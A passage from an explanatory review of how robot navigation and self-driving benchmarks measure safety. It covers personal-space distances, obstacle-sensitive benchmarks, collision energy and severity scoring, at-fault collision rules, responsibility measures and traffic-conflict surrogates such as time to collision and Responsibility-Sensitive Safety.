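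The correction matters because unrelated groupings can agree on many pairs by chance. The 24 runs form 276 pairs. If each grouping splits the runs into two halves of 12, two unrelated groupings will agree on about 50% of the pairs. The full set of eleven measures had an index of −0.04, which in that case means agreement on about 48%. Together, the measures therefore matched the human grouping no better than chance.

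That doesn't contradict the finding that some measures track the ratings. The clustering gives every measure equal weight, so uninformative ones, such as path length, can obscure the useful ones. The scaling may also have weakened the match with the ratings. The team scaled each measure against the other two runs of the same scenario but left the ratings on a common scale, so the ratings could reflect differences between scenarios that the scaling had removed from the measures.

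Smaller sets of measures did better. The best had an index of 0.54 and consisted of average speed, social work per second, time in the intimate and personal zones, and distance to the nearest person. However, the researchers tried all 2,047 combinations on the same 24 runs, so some would probably fit well by luck. The set needs a test on new runs before anyone relies on it.

The raters were also watching moving shapes on a screen. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the psychological effect of sharing a space with the robot. Someone viewing a corridor from above can see that the robot is about to turn, but the person walking towards it may not know.

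### People in the room with the robot

The RESONATE trials filled part of this gap. Thirty people walked around the same type of robot and rated it afterwards. Trepella and colleagues ran each of eight controllers five times in each of eight scenarios, for a total of 320 runs.

In two common scenarios, passing in a corridor and crossing paths with two people, controllers that kept a greater average distance tended to get higher safety ratings. In the corridor, the controller with the largest average distance, 2.30 m, had a mean safety rating of 4.0 out of 5. One that averaged 1.87 m was rated 1.4.

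The result was different at a narrow turn. The controller that kept the largest average distance from people, 0.83 m, had an added penalty for disturbing them. It stopped at the corner just as somebody appeared, and it failed in four of five runs. People rated it 3.6 for safety and 1.0 for naturalness, the lowest possible score. A controller that treated people like any other obstacle kept an average distance of 0.50 m. It didn't always reach the goal either, but it kept moving, and people rated it 4.0 for safety and 3.9 for naturalness.

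With only five runs per combination, most of these differences are tendencies. Among the ratings, only the gap in naturalness at the narrow turn remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, several controllers that spent a lot of time in the intimate zone were among the best liked, which suggests that people care about more than distance.

Zone time also doesn't account for who closed the gap. In one RESONATE scenario, a person followed the robot and blocked its path from about 50 cm away, and all of that time counted toward the robot's zone time. The same question of responsibility arises with collisions.

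In the hallway trials for *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort*, Jafari and colleagues tested speed as well as distance. Each of 32 volunteers walked towards a robot five times in a hallway 3.2 m wide. The robot drove at 1.4 m/s for half of the volunteers and at 2.8 m/s for the rest. They believed the robot was driving itself, but an operator was steering it.

Average comfort was 4.04 out of 5 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one. Comfort rose sharply as the minimum distance increased to around 0.5 m, then levelled off, which gives the 0.5 m threshold some support. Speed and minimum distance were both moderately related to comfort, with almost equal strength.

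Comfort was most strongly related to projected time to collision, which is the distance between robot and person divided by the rate at which it is shrinking. If a robot and a person are 2 m apart and moving toward each other at 1.4 m/s each, the projected time is about 0.7 seconds. If the robot moves at 2.8 m/s instead, it falls to about 0.5 seconds at the same distance. However, when Jafari and colleagues used each variable to predict who would feel comfortable, minimum distance did better than projected time to collision, and a combination of all six variables they recorded did best. The volunteers were mostly in their twenties and trusted robots more than average, so older or warier people might need more room.

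In their other study, on stability and comfort, Jafari and colleagues compared two automatic planners with a remote-controlled robot. People felt more comfortable around the remote-controlled robot, and their answers suggest this was because it moved more smoothly. This makes it a bigger problem that the measures in *Metrics vs Surveys* captured smoothness poorly.

The distance at which a robot starts to move aside can matter, as well as how far it moves. In a pilot study for *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a delivery robot in a corridor. They liked it to move from the middle to the side as they approached. They found it uncomfortably close when it moved at 6 m, and some were confused when it moved at 10 m. The researchers chose 8 m. All of these distances lie in Hall's public zone, so none would count as a problem under the usual thresholds.

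The robot's appearance may matter too. *SensHRPS* (2025), a study of how people feel at set distances from a tall humanoid robot, cites earlier work in which people needed more distance to feel comfortable around very human-like designs.

### A baby or a trash bin

Personal-space measures usually treat all people alike and ignore objects. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots move more carefully near things that are easier to hurt or break. Its benchmark, OSMA-Bench, came out in October 2026 and has 625 navigation tasks in simulated kitchens.

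The tasks use five kitchen layouts, seven routes and 18 obstacles. On a given route in a given kitchen, only the obstacle changes, and it always stands in the same place. It might be a baby in one task and a trash bin in the next. The obstacles fall into three tiers:

- High caution: people and pets.
- Moderate caution: fragile things, such as a vase or a cup of hot chocolate.
- Low caution: robust things, such as a cushion or a wooden crate.

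A robot that passes everything at a distance of 40 cm has no collisions, but it gives a baby no more room than a bin. Bae and colleagues detect this with the Semantic Sensitivity Index (SSI), which they calculate as follows.

1. They group the runs by kitchen and route. This gives 35 groups, in each of which only the obstacle differs.
2. For each run, they record seven features of the robot's motion. One is the smallest gap to the obstacle. The others are the mean and the maximum of speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), each divided by the distance to the obstacle. They compute these six only while the robot is within 1.25 m of it.
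3. They average each feature over the obstacles of each tier in the group.
4. They check whether the three averages are in the expected order, with the largest gap and the gentlest motion near people and pets. The score for this is Kendall's tau, the number of pairs of tiers in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three if there are no ties.
5. They average tau over the groups for each feature, then over the seven features.

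In symbols:

$$SSI = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{f}\frac{1}{|C_f|}\sum_{c \in C_f}\tau(c,f)$$

where $f$ is a feature, $c$ is a group, and $C_f$ is the set of groups with usable data for that feature.

Suppose the average gap in one group is 60 cm for people and pets, 30 cm for fragile things and 40 cm for robust ones. People and pets get more room than either other tier, so two pairs are in the right order. Fragile things get less room than robust ones, so one pair is in the wrong order. Tau is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. An SSI of 1 means the order is right throughout, −1 means it is completely reversed, and a robot that ignores what the obstacle is should score about 0.

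Dividing speed by distance gives a higher ratio when the robot is closer, where the same speed is riskier. At 0.5 m/s, a robot 1 m from a baby has a ratio of 0.5 per second, and at 0.5 m the ratio doubles to 1 per second. If the robot were driving straight at the baby, it would make contact in two seconds from 1 m and in one second from 0.5 m.

Bae and colleagues tested three ways of controlling the robot. To compare agents fairly, they calculated the SSI only from tasks that every agent in the same group finished without a collision.

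| How the agent controls the robot | Successes without collision | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model outputs movements directly | 40.6% to 57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |
| Vision-language model picks the next point to drive to | 77.8% to 89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
| Vision-language model writes a program with clearances and speeds | 94.9% to 99.5% | 0.169 to 0.493 |

None of the agents scored close to 1 on the index. The negative scores in the first row suggest that those agents moved less carefully near people and pets than near boxes, but so few tasks qualified that the scores come from only six of the 35 groups. A safer conclusion is that these agents hit things too often for the index to be very informative about them.

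The program-writing agents are more informative, because the researchers could read the clearances and speeds in each program. When they asked one model, Qwen3.5-9B, only for suitable clearances and speeds, it ordered the obstacles almost perfectly by how much care each needed, scoring 0.98. When the same model had to write the whole program, much of that ordering was lost. The values in the program scored 0.45, and the robot's motion scored 0.38. The first two scores cover only clearance and speed, so they aren't strictly comparable with the score for motion.

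Part of the loss came from a mismatch between the clearance the program sets around the obstacle and the zone in which the robot should slow down. For example, if the slow zone reaches 60 cm from the obstacle, the clearance is 50 cm and the robot's base has a radius of 30 cm, the robot's centre never comes closer than 80 cm and so never enters the slow zone. In the tests, the chosen speeds did not take effect in any task. When Bae and colleagues had the model choose the clearance first and then a slow zone to match, the speeds took effect in 59% of tasks and the SSI rose to 0.58. Collision-free success fell from 98.6% to 95.7%.

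Telling the agents to be careful did not help much. One vision-language-action model had an SSI of 0.011 with a plain instruction. When the instruction named the obstacle and told the model to slow down and keep its distance, its SSI was −0.048 and it reached its goal less often.

The index measures only the order of the tiers, so a robot that passes the bin at 30 cm, the vase at 31 cm and the baby at 32 cm gets a perfect score for clearance. Bae and colleagues therefore report the size of the differences separately. The obstacles also stand still, and a larger obstacle leaves less room to pass. The models were fairly small and had public weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

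### A fixed distance or one that changes

A fixed distance threshold is easy to apply to a log of positions, and two teams that use the same one can compare their results. People's ratings of robots, both in animations and in person, also give it some support. A threshold that varies with speed, setting and who else is present requires more data and more decisions, and each decision gives the evaluator another chance to choose a rule that makes the robot look better.

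But a fixed threshold can be impossible to meet. In a corridor 1.5 m wide, a robot and a person who are each half a metre wide can keep at most 0.5 m between them, even if they press against opposite walls, so the robot will break a 1.2 m limit however well it drives. A robot that passes somebody slowly at 0.4 m also scores worse than one that passes fast at 0.6 m, although the hallway trials suggest that people mind speed about as much as closeness.

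A reasonable compromise is to keep the fixed distances and report more alongside them. An evaluator could give the time the robot spent within 0.45 m and within 1.2 m of a person, state that lower is better, and add the robot's speed while it was that close. A human operator's score on the same route would show how much of the closeness was avoidable. A simulator already has all of this data except the human runs.

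The case for varying the distance is stronger for a robot that has to decide how to move. Industrial safety systems already calculate the gap from speed and stopping time (see the section on warning rates), but that gap is meant to prevent contact, and people may need more room to feel comfortable. Adjusting the distance for who is nearby is harder. OSMA-Bench puts babies, adults and dogs in the same tier and sets no distance for any of them, so somebody would still have to decide how much more room a baby should get than an adult.

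## How hard was the contact, and who caused it?

A collision rate gives the same weight to a car that taps a bollard at 2 km/h while parking and a car that runs into a stopped van at 50 km/h. The second car is going 25 times as fast and, because the energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, carries 625 times as much energy per kilogram. The rate would also count a collision for the second car if it had been stationary and the van had rolled back into it, even though the van would have caused the contact.

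### From speed to force

One common measure of severity is how much each party's speed changes during the contact, which depends on both masses. Suppose a 20 kg robot moving at 1 m/s bumps into a standing 80 kg adult, and the two briefly move on together. Their shared speed is 20/100 of the robot's original speed, or 0.2 m/s, so the adult's speed changes by 0.2 m/s and the robot's by 0.8 m/s. If the robot bumps into a 12 kg toddler instead, the toddler's speed changes by about 0.6 m/s, three times as much as the adult's.

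A person isn't a rigid block, though. When a low robot hits somebody's shin, the lower leg moves first and the rest of the body hardly resists. Grzeskowiak, Gonon and colleagues (2021), in *Crowd against the machine*, allow for this by using a "reflected mass", the mass that the struck body part effectively puts up against the robot. They estimate about 4 kg for a foot, 13 kg for a lower leg and 24 kg for an upper leg, based on average adults. The energy that the collision absorbs is then

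$$\Delta E = \frac{1}{2}\,\mu\,v_{rel}^2, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_{ref}} + \frac{1}{m_{rob}}\right)^{-1}$$

where $m_{ref}$ is the reflected mass, $m_{rob}$ is the robot's mass, and $v_{rel}$ is the speed at which the two approach each other. For a 20 kg robot and a lower leg, $\mu$ is about 7.9 kg. At 1 m/s the collision absorbs about 4 J. If the person is also walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the closing speed doubles and the energy rises to about 16 J.

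How much a 4 J impact hurts depends on the stopping distance and the contact area. The average force is the energy divided by the distance over which bumper, clothing and flesh compress. If they compress by 1 cm, the force is about 400 N. With foam that compresses by 5 cm, it is about 80 N. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so 400 N produces 100 N/cm² when a metal edge touches 4 cm² of shin, but 4 N/cm² when a flat panel touches 100 cm².

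Robot arms that may touch people, like the one in the first section, have to stay within limits on both force and pressure. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 relate to the onset of pain, not injury, and they are stricter when contact traps a body part than when the person can recoil from a brief knock. A simulator that models people as rigid shapes can't check these limits because it doesn't represent how much anything deforms on contact, but it can estimate the energy of the collision from speeds and masses.

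### Collisions and energy in a simulated crowd

Grzeskowiak and colleagues compared three controllers by sending a simulated robot 40 m along a corridor 10 m wide, through crowds of 50 to 350 people. The baseline drove straight toward the goal without avoiding anyone. DWA, an older method that picks the best speed and turn the robot can reach in the next moment, treated people as stationary obstacles. RVO predicted where people were about to go and left part of the avoiding to them.

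The first two columns of figures come from the paper, and dividing the second by the first gives the third.

| Controller | Collisions per second | Energy absorbed per second | Energy per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.624 | 2.568 J | 4.1 J |
| DWA | 0.610 | 2.285 J | 3.7 J |
| RVO | 0.311 | 0.901 J | 2.9 J |

DWA reduced collisions per second by only 2% compared with ignoring people. Its collisions were also slightly milder, so it absorbed 11% less energy per second. RVO halved the collision rate and, because its collisions were also milder, cut the energy rate by 65%.

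These averages could obscure a few hard collisions among many light ones, but the paper also gives histograms of collision energy. The spread of energies was broadly similar for all three controllers, though the baseline had more high-energy collisions and fewer low-energy ones than RVO. DWA had the most collisions at every energy level, but its runs also took longer, which gave it more time in which to collide.

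The collision rates are so high that the physics engine may have reported some bumps more than once. At 0.624 collisions per second, a robot that crosses the corridor in 40 seconds would have about 25 collisions. The energy figures also leave out any fall after the collision, which may cause most of the injury when someone trips over a small robot.

In the thinnest crowd, all three controllers had close to a perfect score for avoiding contact. The baseline ignored people, but the simulated pedestrians walked around it, so neither the number of collisions nor their energy would have revealed this flaw there.

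### Partial credit for slowing down

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, built severity into the score of a driving test. They edit recordings of real drives so that another vehicle will collide with the tested car in about four seconds unless the car reacts. The other vehicle is either standing in the car's lane, drifting into it from the opposite direction, or crossing from the side. The test is closed-loop, with software generating new camera images as the car moves. Each run receives a score out of five, in the spirit of the star ratings that Euro NCAP gives new cars:

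$$NNS = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max\left(0,\ 1 - \dfrac{v_i}{v_r}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the relative speed of the two vehicles at impact, and $v_r$ is what that speed would have been if the car had done nothing. If the car would have hit at 20 m/s but brakes and hits at 8 m/s, it scores 4 × (1 − 0.4), or 2.4.

In the scenes with an oncoming vehicle, the planner with the slightly lower collision rate got a much worse score. Braking alone can't prevent these crashes, because the other vehicle keeps coming, so the car has to steer. A simple program that only braked when it detected something close ahead crashed in 100% of runs and scored 1.80. UniAD, a neural network planner tested without its usual collision-avoidance correction, crashed in 98.4% and scored 0.10. The braking program never avoided a crash, so its whole score came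 from slowing down, and 1.80 out of 4 means that it removed about 45% of the impact speed on average. UniAD's few clean runs account for about 0.08 of its 0.10, so it had hardly slowed when it crashed.

A newer paper, *PrismAD* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026), lists two planners with similar collision rates in the scenes with a stationary vehicle. One version of the PrismAD planner crashed in 72.4% of runs and scored 2.50, while Impromptu-VLA crashed in 70.0% and scored 1.77. The same arithmetic, subtracting five points for each clean run, gives an average of about 1.5 points per crash for PrismAD and about 0.4 for Impromptu-VLA. PrismAD had therefore cut its impact speed by nearly 40% on average, compared with about 10% for Impromptu-VLA.

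Some of the formula's choices are debatable. A car loses at least one point for any contact, however gentle. The remaining points decrease in proportion to impact speed, but energy depends on the square of speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of the energy and earns only half of those points. Suppose one car avoids the crash in 40% of runs and hits at full speed in the rest, while another always hits at half speed. Both score 2.0, although the second car's average impact energy per run is less than half the first's.

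The score is also relative to the speed in each scene, so slowing from 20 to 10 m/s earns the same two points as slowing from 4 to 2 m/s, although the faster impact has 25 times the energy. None of the scenes involves hitting a pedestrian, because the image software could only handle rigid objects.

### Active and passive collisions

In the scenes with oncoming traffic, the other driver makes the first mistake. Evaluators have tried several rules for deciding whether a collision should then count against the tested car, which is a separate question from how hard the collision was.

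*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest rules for deciding who caused a collision. A collision with a person is active if the robot is moving faster than 0.1 m/s and the person is within 1.5 m, in a 90-degree sector in front of it. Any other collision with a person is passive, which covers somebody walking into a stationary robot but also a moving robot touching somebody beside or behind it.

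This rule is more lenient than the passive safety described in the first section, under which a robot may never collide while moving. If a robot drives past somebody at full speed and clips them with its side, the collision could count as only passive. The rule can also be too harsh, because a collision counts as active when a child runs head on into a robot that is braking but still moving at 0.2 m/s.

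Vaglio and colleagues tested several controllers in simulated corridors, rooms and crowds. Their own best controller, CALF, ended 3.3% of episodes in an active collision and 0.9% in a passive one. DWA ended 0.9% in an active collision and 1.2% in a passive one. Active collisions include those with walls and furniture. More than half of DWA's collisions were passive, compared with about a fifth of CALF's. DWA was often stationary when people were near and ran out of time in 20.1% of episodes, so it probably gave people more chances to walk into it.

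CALF's training also used this distinction, with a penalty of 50 points for an active collision, 3.5 for a passive one and 9 for running out of time. A robot stuck in a stream of people therefore loses fewer points if somebody walks into it than if it waits until the episode ends. CALF's low passive collision rate suggests that it didn't learn to exploit this, but the test isn't conclusive, because the simulated people ignored the robot in training and avoided it in the tests.

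### At-fault rules for driverless cars

Driving benchmarks have similar rules. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of nuPlan, a benchmark built on 1,282 hours of recorded driving. The tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary, a road user in front of it, or a road user in an adjacent lane while changing lanes. It isn't penalised if another vehicle runs into it from behind or hits it while it is stopped.

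The car then gets a collision score of 1 if it had no at-fault collisions, 0.5 if it had one with an object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it had two or more with objects or any with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. The score uses the type of thing hit as a rough proxy for severity and ignores impact speed, so brushing two cones gives the same score as hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h.

*NAVSIM* (2024) applies a version of these rules to a four-second plan, which the simulated car follows while other road users repeat their recorded movements. It ignores some collisions, such as those that happen while the car is stationary. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), a later version gives an agent full marks on any measure that the recorded human driver also violated. This is sensible if the recording has errors or nobody could have complied, but it also excuses an agent for repeating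 a human mistake.

Papers don't always label at-fault collision rates as such in their results. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports a "Collision Rate" on a large private dataset and calculates it by NAVSIM's at-fault method. A reader who skipped the method's description would assume the figure covered every collision.

All these rules rely on positions and movements at the moment of contact, so their results may differ from what a court or a witness would call fault. If an oncoming driver drifts into the car's lane and the two meet head on, nuPlan's rule, taken literally, would count the collision against the car because the other vehicle is in front of it. If the car drives straight into a junction and a speeding driver hits its side, the rule would not count the collision against the car, even if the car had plenty of time to brake.

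### Who got out of the way?

At-fault rules apply only after a collision, so they can't detect a robot that relies on everyone else to avoid it. Most other measures can't either. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated a robot and a person walking straight towards each other, where only one of them would give way. The average clearance was 1.18 m and the shortest time to collision was 3.63 seconds, whichever one gave way. The robot scored better on smoothness when it kept going, because it never had to turn or slow down.

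Their Responsibility measure tries to identify who resolved the conflict, and Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, extended it. At each moment, they predict how close the two will come if both keep their present speed and direction. The conflict potential is

$$CP = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{r_1 + r_2}\right)$$

where $d$ is the predicted distance between their centres at the closest point, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their radii. With radii of 0.5 m, a head-on course gives 1, a predicted distance of 25 cm gives 0.75, and a predicted distance of 1 m or more gives 0. They then multiply the potential by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the last 12 seconds before the closest point, because people 100 m apart have no reason to react yet.

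To find out who changed the conflict, they recalculate it at each step as if one party had kept its previous velocity. If the actual conflict is lower, that party gets credit for the reduction. If it is higher, that party has made the conflict worse. The measures add these changes up over the encounter:

$$R_x = \frac{1}{C_{total}}\int CC_x^-\,dt \qquad\qquad E_x = \frac{1}{C_{total}}\int CC_x^+\,dt$$

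Here $R_x$ is the Responsibility of party $x$ and $E_x$ is its Engagement. $CC_x^-$ and $CC_x^+$ are the amounts by which it reduces and increases the conflict, and $C_{total}$ is all the conflict that built up. Whatever neither party caused goes to "time". If the two parties walk straight into each other, time gets 100% of the Responsibility. If only the person steps aside, the person gets 100%, and if both step aside equally, each gets 50%.

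In one experiment, a robot crossed a 10 m square containing 20 simulated people, 50 times with each of three controllers. When the robot ignored everyone, people had a median Responsibility of about 99% in their encounters with it. The robot's median was about 3% with a version of DWA that could detect obstacles only within 1 m, and about 33% with the same avoidance model as the simulated people. Responsibility therefore differed widely between controllers that might all have had few collisions.

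Engagement can detect a different fault, where the robot helps to create a conflict. In another test, two people, Alice and Bob, walked towards the robot. When the robot went between them, it swerved around Alice towards Bob and caused 56% of the build-up of its conflict with him. When it went around both people on Alice's side, it had no conflict with Bob.

Whether a high or low share is good depends on the situation. A person being overtaken from behind by a faster robot should have a Responsibility near zero, since they can't see it coming. If they have to jump aside and get 100%, the robot has behaved very badly. Probst and colleagues acknowledge that someone who reacts early gets less credit than someone who reacts late, because the weight is still low at that stage, which is awkward for a measure of considerate behaviour. The shares also don't reflect how serious a conflict was, so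 someone can get 100% for avoiding either a slight brush or a head-on collision. All the evidence so far comes from simulated people.

### Count every collision, or only those at fault?

The case for counting only at-fault collisions is strongest when the other traffic is replayed from recordings. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report both all collisions and at-fault collisions for the same agents. They trained each agent to drive in simulation by having copies of it practise together, with or without some examples of human driving to imitate. They then tested each agent in 10,000 recorded traffic scenes, where the other road users followed their original paths and couldn't react.

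| Human driving data used | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% |

The program with 10 minutes of human data had more collisions than the one with none, but fewer that were its fault, although the margins of error for the at-fault rates overlap. Cornelisse and colleagues observed that programs without human data can drive aggressively through narrow gaps, while those with human data wait for others to pass. Waiting is risky when the other cars are replayed from a recording, because the car behind will drive into a car that has stopped.

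A second test supports that explanation. When copies of the same program controlled all the vehicles, so the car behind could brake, both programs had a collision rate of 1.0%. Most of the extra collisions in the recorded scenes therefore probably came from the replay. Counting them against the program would have penalised it for driving more patiently.

An at-fault count can hide bad driving. It leaves out crashes in which a car brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind, or doesn't give way to a driver who has misjudged a junction. Human drivers regularly prevent crashes that would have been somebody else's fault, and a car that can't do this is more dangerous than its at-fault rate suggests. Passengers also undergo the same change in speed no matter who caused the crash.

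Neither count shows whether the agent could have prevented the collision, which is what matters. NeuroNCAP comes closer, because in its scenes another vehicle is in the way or on a collision course, but the car can still prevent the crash by braking or steering in time. Every collision there can therefore fairly be counted against the car, even when another driver created the danger. However, somebody has to design such scenes by hand, and they don't show how often similar situations arise in ordinary traffic.

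For ordinary test runs, the total collision count is the better headline figure when other road users can react, and the at-fault count deserves more weight when they can't. Evaluators can publish both without extra work, since they have to detect every collision before deciding which ones to excuse. If a paper gives only the at-fault rate, readers can't tell whether the excused collisions were unavoidable hits from behind or cases where the car could have braked.

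## How are near misses measured in traffic, and do they predict crashes?

At-fault counts and total counts both depend on collisions, which are rare at any one place on real roads. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses police records for five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. Over three years, each junction had between one and eight crashes between vehicles. A junction with one crash in three years averages 0.33 a year, but because of chance, its true long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.86. If the city changed that junction's layout, it might need a decade or more of crash records to tell whether the change helped.

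Researchers at LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University in Sweden, give other reasons to count near misses instead of crashes. Official records leave out many crashes, and people fill in crash reports afterwards, so important details can be missing. The researchers also consider it unethical for road safety work to routinely wait for accidents to happen.

### The traffic conflict method

In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) proposed detecting near misses objectively with a scale based on the time left until two vehicles would collide. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, credit a second measure, post-encroachment time, to Brian Allen, Tom Shin and Peter Cooper, who published it in 1978.

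The Lund group began its own studies in 1973. According to *An Updating of the Use and Further Development*, a progress report on its work, the basic hypothesis was that conflicts of a certain seriousness have a distinct relation to accidents. Once researchers know that relation, they can watch a junction for a short time and calculate its crash risk. For example, if one serious conflict in 10,000 ends in a crash, a junction with 20 serious conflicts a day, or 7,300 a year, should have about 0.7 crashes a year. Christer Hydén set out the Swedish version of the method in a 1987 doctoral thesis. *AgenticConflictLens* (2026), a paper on finding conflicts in long traffic videos, still cites it.

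In traffic safety research, a conflict is an encounter in which road users come so close in space and time that they risk a collision unless one of them changes speed or direction. Researchers usually reserve the term "near miss" for the more severe conflicts, which they identify by a threshold on one of the measures below (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026, *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*).

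### Time, braking and the gap at a crossing

Time to collision, as in the first section, assumes that both road users keep their present speed and direction. For one car following another, it is

$$TTC = \begin{cases} \dfrac{s}{v_f - v_l} & \text{if } v_f > v_l \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the gap between the cars, $v_f$ is the speed of the following car and $v_l$ is the speed of the leading car.

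Required deceleration is the constant braking that would just prevent contact if the leading car kept its speed:

$$a_{req} = \frac{(v_f - v_l)^2}{2s}$$

Suppose a car is 20 m behind another and gaining on it at 10 m/s. The time to collision is 20/10, or 2 seconds. The required deceleration is 10²/(2 × 20), or 2.5 m/s², which is fairly ordinary braking. At that rate the closing speed falls to zero in 4 seconds. It averages 5 m/s during that time, so the gap shrinks by 20 m.

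This calculation does not include the driver's reaction time. If the driver takes one second to start braking, only 10 m of the gap remains, and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s².

*Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses both measures, because time to collision doesn't show how hard the car would have to brake. A car that is 40 m behind another and closing at 20 m/s is also 2 seconds from collision, but it would have to brake at 5 m/s², twice as hard as in the first case.

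Post-encroachment time suits paths that cross. It is the time between the moment $t_1$ when the first road user leaves the area where the paths cross and the moment $t_2$ when the second one enters it:

$$PET = t_2 - t_1$$

If a cyclist clears a car's path one second before the car gets there, the post-encroachment time is one second. The two may never have been on a collision course, so their time to collision may have been infinite throughout.

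| Situation | Time to collision | Required deceleration | Post-encroachment time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m gap, closing at 10 m/s | 2 s | 2.5 m/s² | Does not apply |
| 40 m gap, closing at 20 m/s | 2 s | 5 m/s² | Does not apply |
| 2 m gap, equal speeds | Infinite | 0 | Does not apply |
| Cyclist clears the car's path 1 s before it arrives, both at steady speed | Infinite | 0 | 1 s |

Post-encroachment time doesn't require a guess about what would have happened. Salah and colleagues point out that it can't trigger a warning, because its value isn't known until the encounter is over. It can also make a dangerous encounter look safe. If a driver brakes hard, stops just short of a pedestrian and waits three seconds before moving on, the post-encroachment time is more than three seconds, even though the time to collision would have been short during the approach.

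Papers on driverless cars define post-encroachment time in different ways. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025), a test-track study, divides the vehicle's distance by its speed, both measured when the pedestrian leaves the vehicle's path. A vehicle 6 m away and moving at 5 m/s gets a value of 1.2 seconds, even if it then brakes and arrives much later. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) compares the times at which the two road users reach their closest point, and computes the measure only for pairs that come within 5 m of each other.

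Time to collision also needs a different calculation at junctions, where vehicles approach at an angle. Liu and colleagues find the shortest distance between the two vehicles' outlines along their direction of relative motion, then divide it by their relative speed. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that the car-following version of the formula differs from more complete versions by roughly 20%, even in close calls with times below 1.5 seconds.

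### Where to draw the line

A common threshold for a critical time to collision is 1.5 seconds. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models to generate driving scenarios, counts a near miss at 1 second and an unsafe event at 0.5 seconds.

The thresholds for post-encroachment time vary even more. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) lists one convention in which less than 1 second is a serious conflict and more than 2 seconds is normal. It also lists a critical threshold of 1.5 seconds and a default of 5 seconds in the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model, a conflict-analysis program. A car that crosses 3 seconds behind a cyclist is therefore normal traffic under the first convention but a conflict under the 5-second default.

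Most studies keep only the lowest time to collision in each encounter. An alternative is to add up the time spent below the threshold, much as a warning rate does for distance. If one car's time to collision drops to 1.4 seconds for an instant and another's stays there for ten seconds, the two have the same minimum but very different totals.

### Two metres apart and no time to collision

The third row of the table shows a serious failure of both time to collision and required deceleration. Suppose two cars travel 2 m apart, each at 30 m/s. Neither measure indicates any danger, because the gap isn't closing. Time to collision is infinite, but that means only that the cars won't touch if both keep the same speed and direction. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s², they will touch after about 0.8 seconds, before many drivers would have begun to brake.

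Responsibility-Sensitive Safety covers this case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The rule bases the following distance on a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

$$d_{min} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{acc}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{acc})^2}{2\,b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{max}}\right)$$

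In this formula, $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ is now the speed of the front car. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{acc}$. It then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at $b_{max}$ at most.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s and the response time is one second. During that second the rear car may speed up at 2 m/s², and it then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m and reaches 22 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 m.

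A driver who keeps the usual two-second gap at that speed leaves only 40 m, so with these values a lot of careful human driving would count as unsafe under the rule. The safe distance depends heavily on the values chosen. With a response time of 0.2 seconds, it falls to about 31 m. If the response time stays at one second but the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², the distance falls to about 26 m. Anyone who reports how often a car broke the rule therefore has to include these values.

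The calculation resembles the protective separation distance for industrial robots, since both add up the distance travelled during reaction and braking. The road rule subtracts the front car's stopping distance, whereas the industrial one assumes that the person keeps approaching the robot.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the full set of rules as promising zero accidents if every car follows them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) supports part of that promise with a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions between cars travelling in line. The proof holds for cars that brake as the formula assumes. On ice, the rear car may not be able to brake at $b_{min}$, and a front car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than it could by braking.

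### From near misses to a crash rate

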